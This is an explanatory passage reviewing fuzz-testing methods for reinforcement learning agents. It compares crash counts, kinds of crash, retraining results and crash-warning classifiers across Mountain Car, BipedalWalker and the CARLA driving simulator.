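MDPFuzz shows that reward guidance can help or hurt. In Cart Pole, where the reward is uninformative, it needs almost five times as many tests as random testing. In Mountain Car, where low-reward starts surround the failures, it needs by far the fewest tests, 96, although that count excludes 2,000 preparatory runs. Prior Random Testing needs more tests in Mountain Car, partly because the failures are not quite where the researchers expected them, but it finds a failure faster, in 2.2 seconds against 4.7 for MDPFuzz.

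The diffusion-based generator found a failure in only one of its 20 attempts at Mountain Car. The generator's training did not converge properly, so this result may reflect that implementation more than generators in general.

Prior Random Testing depends on knowing what makes a task hard, and Ruderman's mazes show that an agent can fail where a person would expect no difficulty. Spreading the tests evenly partly guards against this. In three of the environments, Lin and colleagues tested agents trained with different algorithms and found clusters of failures where they expected them, along with scattered failures elsewhere. Agents trained in different ways tended to fail in similar places, much as Ruderman's agents did.

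### Six methods with twelve hours each

The studies so far use different agents, budgets and definitions of success, and in each one the new method performs well. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared existing methods under the same conditions. Each method had 12 hours on each of three tasks, and each run was repeated five times. The tasks were Mountain Car; BipedalWalker, in which a two-legged robot crosses rough ground; and CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. In random tests, the agents failed from 1.1, 1.6 and 7.2 per cent of starting states, respectively.

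Apart from random testing, the comparison included five methods:

- **MDPFuzz** makes small changes to promising starts. The researchers used a faster version from a later replication, which had found that simple rules often beat the original measure of coverage.
- **QDFuzz** looks for starts that make the agent do badly in many different ways.
- **CureFuzz** favours unfamiliar situations, which it recognises because one network predicts another's output badly there.
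- **SeqDivFuzz** stops a run early if it looks too similar to previous ones.
- **The diffusion-based generator** learns what normal starts look like and then produces unusual ones.

A crash counts only if a separately trained, stronger policy succeeds from the same start. This excludes unwinnable states, such as one in which a car begins too close to an obstacle to stop. The stronger policies never failed in random tests on the first two tasks but failed from 2.5 per cent of starts in CARLA.

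The rule can undercount avoidable failures because it discards every start from which both policies fail, even if a third policy could succeed. A tester who wants to find missing behaviours should examine the discarded crashes separately, since both policies may lack the same behaviour.

The table shows the average number of valid crashes, followed by the share of all runs that produced one.

| Method | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
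|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 11,945 (3.3%) | 291 (15.2%) |
| Random testing | 8,026 (1.8%) | 157 (6.6%) |
| QDFuzz | 7,330 (5.6%) | 195 (9.0%) |
| Diffusion-based generator | 1,050 (1.0%) | 188 (7.9%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,000 (1.1%) | 140 (6.3%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 97 (1.3%) | 77 (3.8%) |

On BipedalWalker, random testing beat four of the five specialised methods, mainly because it is fast. It completed about 445,000 runs in 12 hours, while the generator completed 101,000. QDFuzz was about three times as likely as random testing to find a crash in any one run but completed fewer than a third as many runs. The generator was both slower than random testing and less likely to produce a valid crash in any one run, so speed only partly explains the generator's result.

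CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes on BipedalWalker in all five repeats, one for each seed the researchers supplied, probably because it stops using a seed after the first crash. According to Kang and colleagues, both CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard seeds so aggressively that they ran out of seeds before the 12 hours were up, so their totals partly reflect how they discard seeds.

In CARLA, a run takes about 18 seconds and every method completes roughly 2,000 runs, so a good choice of start matters more than speed. MDPFuzz finds almost twice as many crashes as random testing. However, its crash count had a standard deviation of about 160 across five repeats, so its true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 90 to 490, and the evidence for its lead in CARLA alone is weak. MDPFuzz beat every other method in the researchers' significance test, but that test seems to pool the three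 tasks.

The generator found 188 crashes, only slightly more than random testing's 157. On Mountain Car, it found 1,210 failures, while random testing found 5,731 and MDPFuzz 5,861. Diffusion models therefore don't always work as well in testing as Wang's did at a simulated junction. Wang's model learned to produce failures, whereas this generator learns what is normal and then searches for starts that differ from it, which the agent may still handle well.

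### Many crashes or many kinds of crash

Kang's group counts two crashes as different if either the starting conditions or the agent's path differs. When the starting conditions are lists of decimal numbers, almost every crash is different by this definition, and 11,945 crashes could all come from one flaw. The researchers therefore also grouped the crashes by starting conditions and, separately, by how the agent moved.

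| Method | BipedalWalker, starts | BipedalWalker, movements | CARLA, starts | CARLA, movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Random testing | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Diffusion-based generator | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |

In CARLA, the order is almost reversed. MDPFuzz finds the most crashes (291) but the fewest kinds of movement, while the generator finds the most kinds in 188 crashes. A tester who wants to know what an agent has failed to learn may therefore get more from the generator. On BipedalWalker, however, the generator has the lowest score, so its variety in CARLA doesn't carry over.

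Varied starts do not guarantee varied failures either. The crashes SeqDivFuzz found on BipedalWalker begin in eight kinds of situation but follow only two kinds of movement. The group counts are rough, and so many of them are exactly 2.0 that this is probably the lowest number the grouping method can return. A count of 2.0 may therefore mean that the crashes form no clear groups. Xu and colleagues avoided relying on a single grouping by repeating theirs with every number of groups from 2 to 40.

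As a check, Kang and colleagues looked at four BipedalWalker crashes from two of the groups. In one group the robot lost its footing at low speed and fell forwards, and in the other it failed to recover its posture and fell backwards. Groups of movements can therefore correspond to different causes, though four examples are too few to tell how often they do.

The methods also found crashes from almost entirely different seeds. Combining several of them should therefore reveal more than giving one method more time.

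### Retraining on the crashes

If a crash shows what an agent has not learned, training the agent on that crash should help. Kang and colleagues tested this on BipedalWalker. For each method, they retrained the agent on 10,000 steps from that method's crashes and 90,000 ordinary steps, sampling the crash steps ten times as often. Then they ran all six methods again for 12 hours each.

A negative number in the table means that a method found fewer crashes after retraining. The last column comes from 1,000 separate random starts, of which the original agent failed 16.

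| Source of the crashes | Crashes found by the same method | Crashes found by random testing | Failures in 1,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8% | −8% | 26 |
| MDPFuzz | −20% | −11% | 13 |
| QDFuzz | −42% | +15% | 19 |
| Diffusion-based generator | −14% | +28% | 13 |
| CureFuzz | 0% | +48% | 17 |
| SeqDivFuzz | −12% | −18% | 16 |

Retraining on the crashes QDFuzz found gave the best result in the first column, but it made the agent worse against random testing, and MDPFuzz found 31 per cent more crashes in it than before. In the last column, retraining fixed 12 of the original agent's 16 failures but caused 15 new ones from starts that the original agent had handled, for a total of 19. A tester who checks a repair only with the method that found the problem could easily miss the new failures.

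SeqDivFuzz found the fewest crashes, but retraining the agent on them was the only repair that reduced the number of crashes found by each of the six methods. The reductions ranged from 2 to 79.5 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the variety of the crashes, which is plausible, but they report only one figure for each combination of repair and method, so chance may explain part of the pattern.

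The last two columns also give conflicting results. After the agent was retrained on the generator's crashes, random testing found 28 per cent more crashes in 12 hours, but failures among the 1,000 starts fell from 16 to 13. Differences of a few failures in 1,000 starts could be chance, so the 12-hour counts are probably more reliable.

### Warning of a crash

Crashes can also be used to train a monitor that warns when the agent is in trouble. Kang's group trained classifiers to distinguish the last 25 steps before a crash from 25 random steps of a successful run. The classifiers were right in 93 to 100 per cent of cases, even when the test crashes came from a different method than the training crashes. Always predicting "no crash" would have been right in about 70 per cent of cases.

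The crashes from different methods evidently have something in common. The examples include the last steps, so the common feature may only be that the robot is already falling. The result doesn't show how early a warning would come, or whether it would leave time to prevent the crash.

False alarms are rare for a single stretch of 25 steps but would add up over a full run. If a monitor gave a false alarm on 0.24 per cent of stretches, a typical figure in the study, and checked 12 separate stretches in a run of 300 steps, it would give a false alarm in about 2.8 per cent of successful runs. For an agent that crashes in 16 of 1,000 runs, there would be about 28 false alarms.

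### When guidance is worth its cost

MDPFuzz performs best in Kang's comparison but finds almost no failures in Xu's. The two studies used different tasks and limits. Kang's methods had 12 hours, while Xu's had 50 simulator runs. DreamTest takes about 30 seconds to rank 3,000 candidates. At the speeds in Kang's study, random testing could complete about 300 runs of BipedalWalker in that time and find five or six crashes, but in CARLA it would not finish a second run. A slow but accurate way of ranking candidates is therefore most useful when each run takes a long time, as in a detailed simulator or on a physical robot.

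None of these experiments tests whether an agent's Q-values help find states in which it fails. The fuzzers in Kang's comparison rely on rewards, novelty or variety, and the failure predictors learn from outcomes. STARLA and DRLFuzz do use Q-values, but neither Lin's nor Kang's group included them. Even those two methods do not test whether a state with high, low or widely spread Q-values reveals a missing behaviour sooner than another state would.

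Kang's Mountain Car agent would be convenient to test because it is a deep Q-network and has 10,000 starts available. A tester could run it from the 50 starts with the lowest estimated values, the 50 with the highest, and the 50 with the widest gap between the estimated values of the actions, then compare the failures with those from 50 random starts and 50 chosen by a failure predictor. At a failure rate of 1.1 per cent, 50 random starts would include a failure less than half the time, so the random selection would need many repeats. Measuring how soon each selection reveals a missing behaviour, rather than just any failure, would also require an agent known to lack one, such as an agent that never learned to roll backwards to gain speed.
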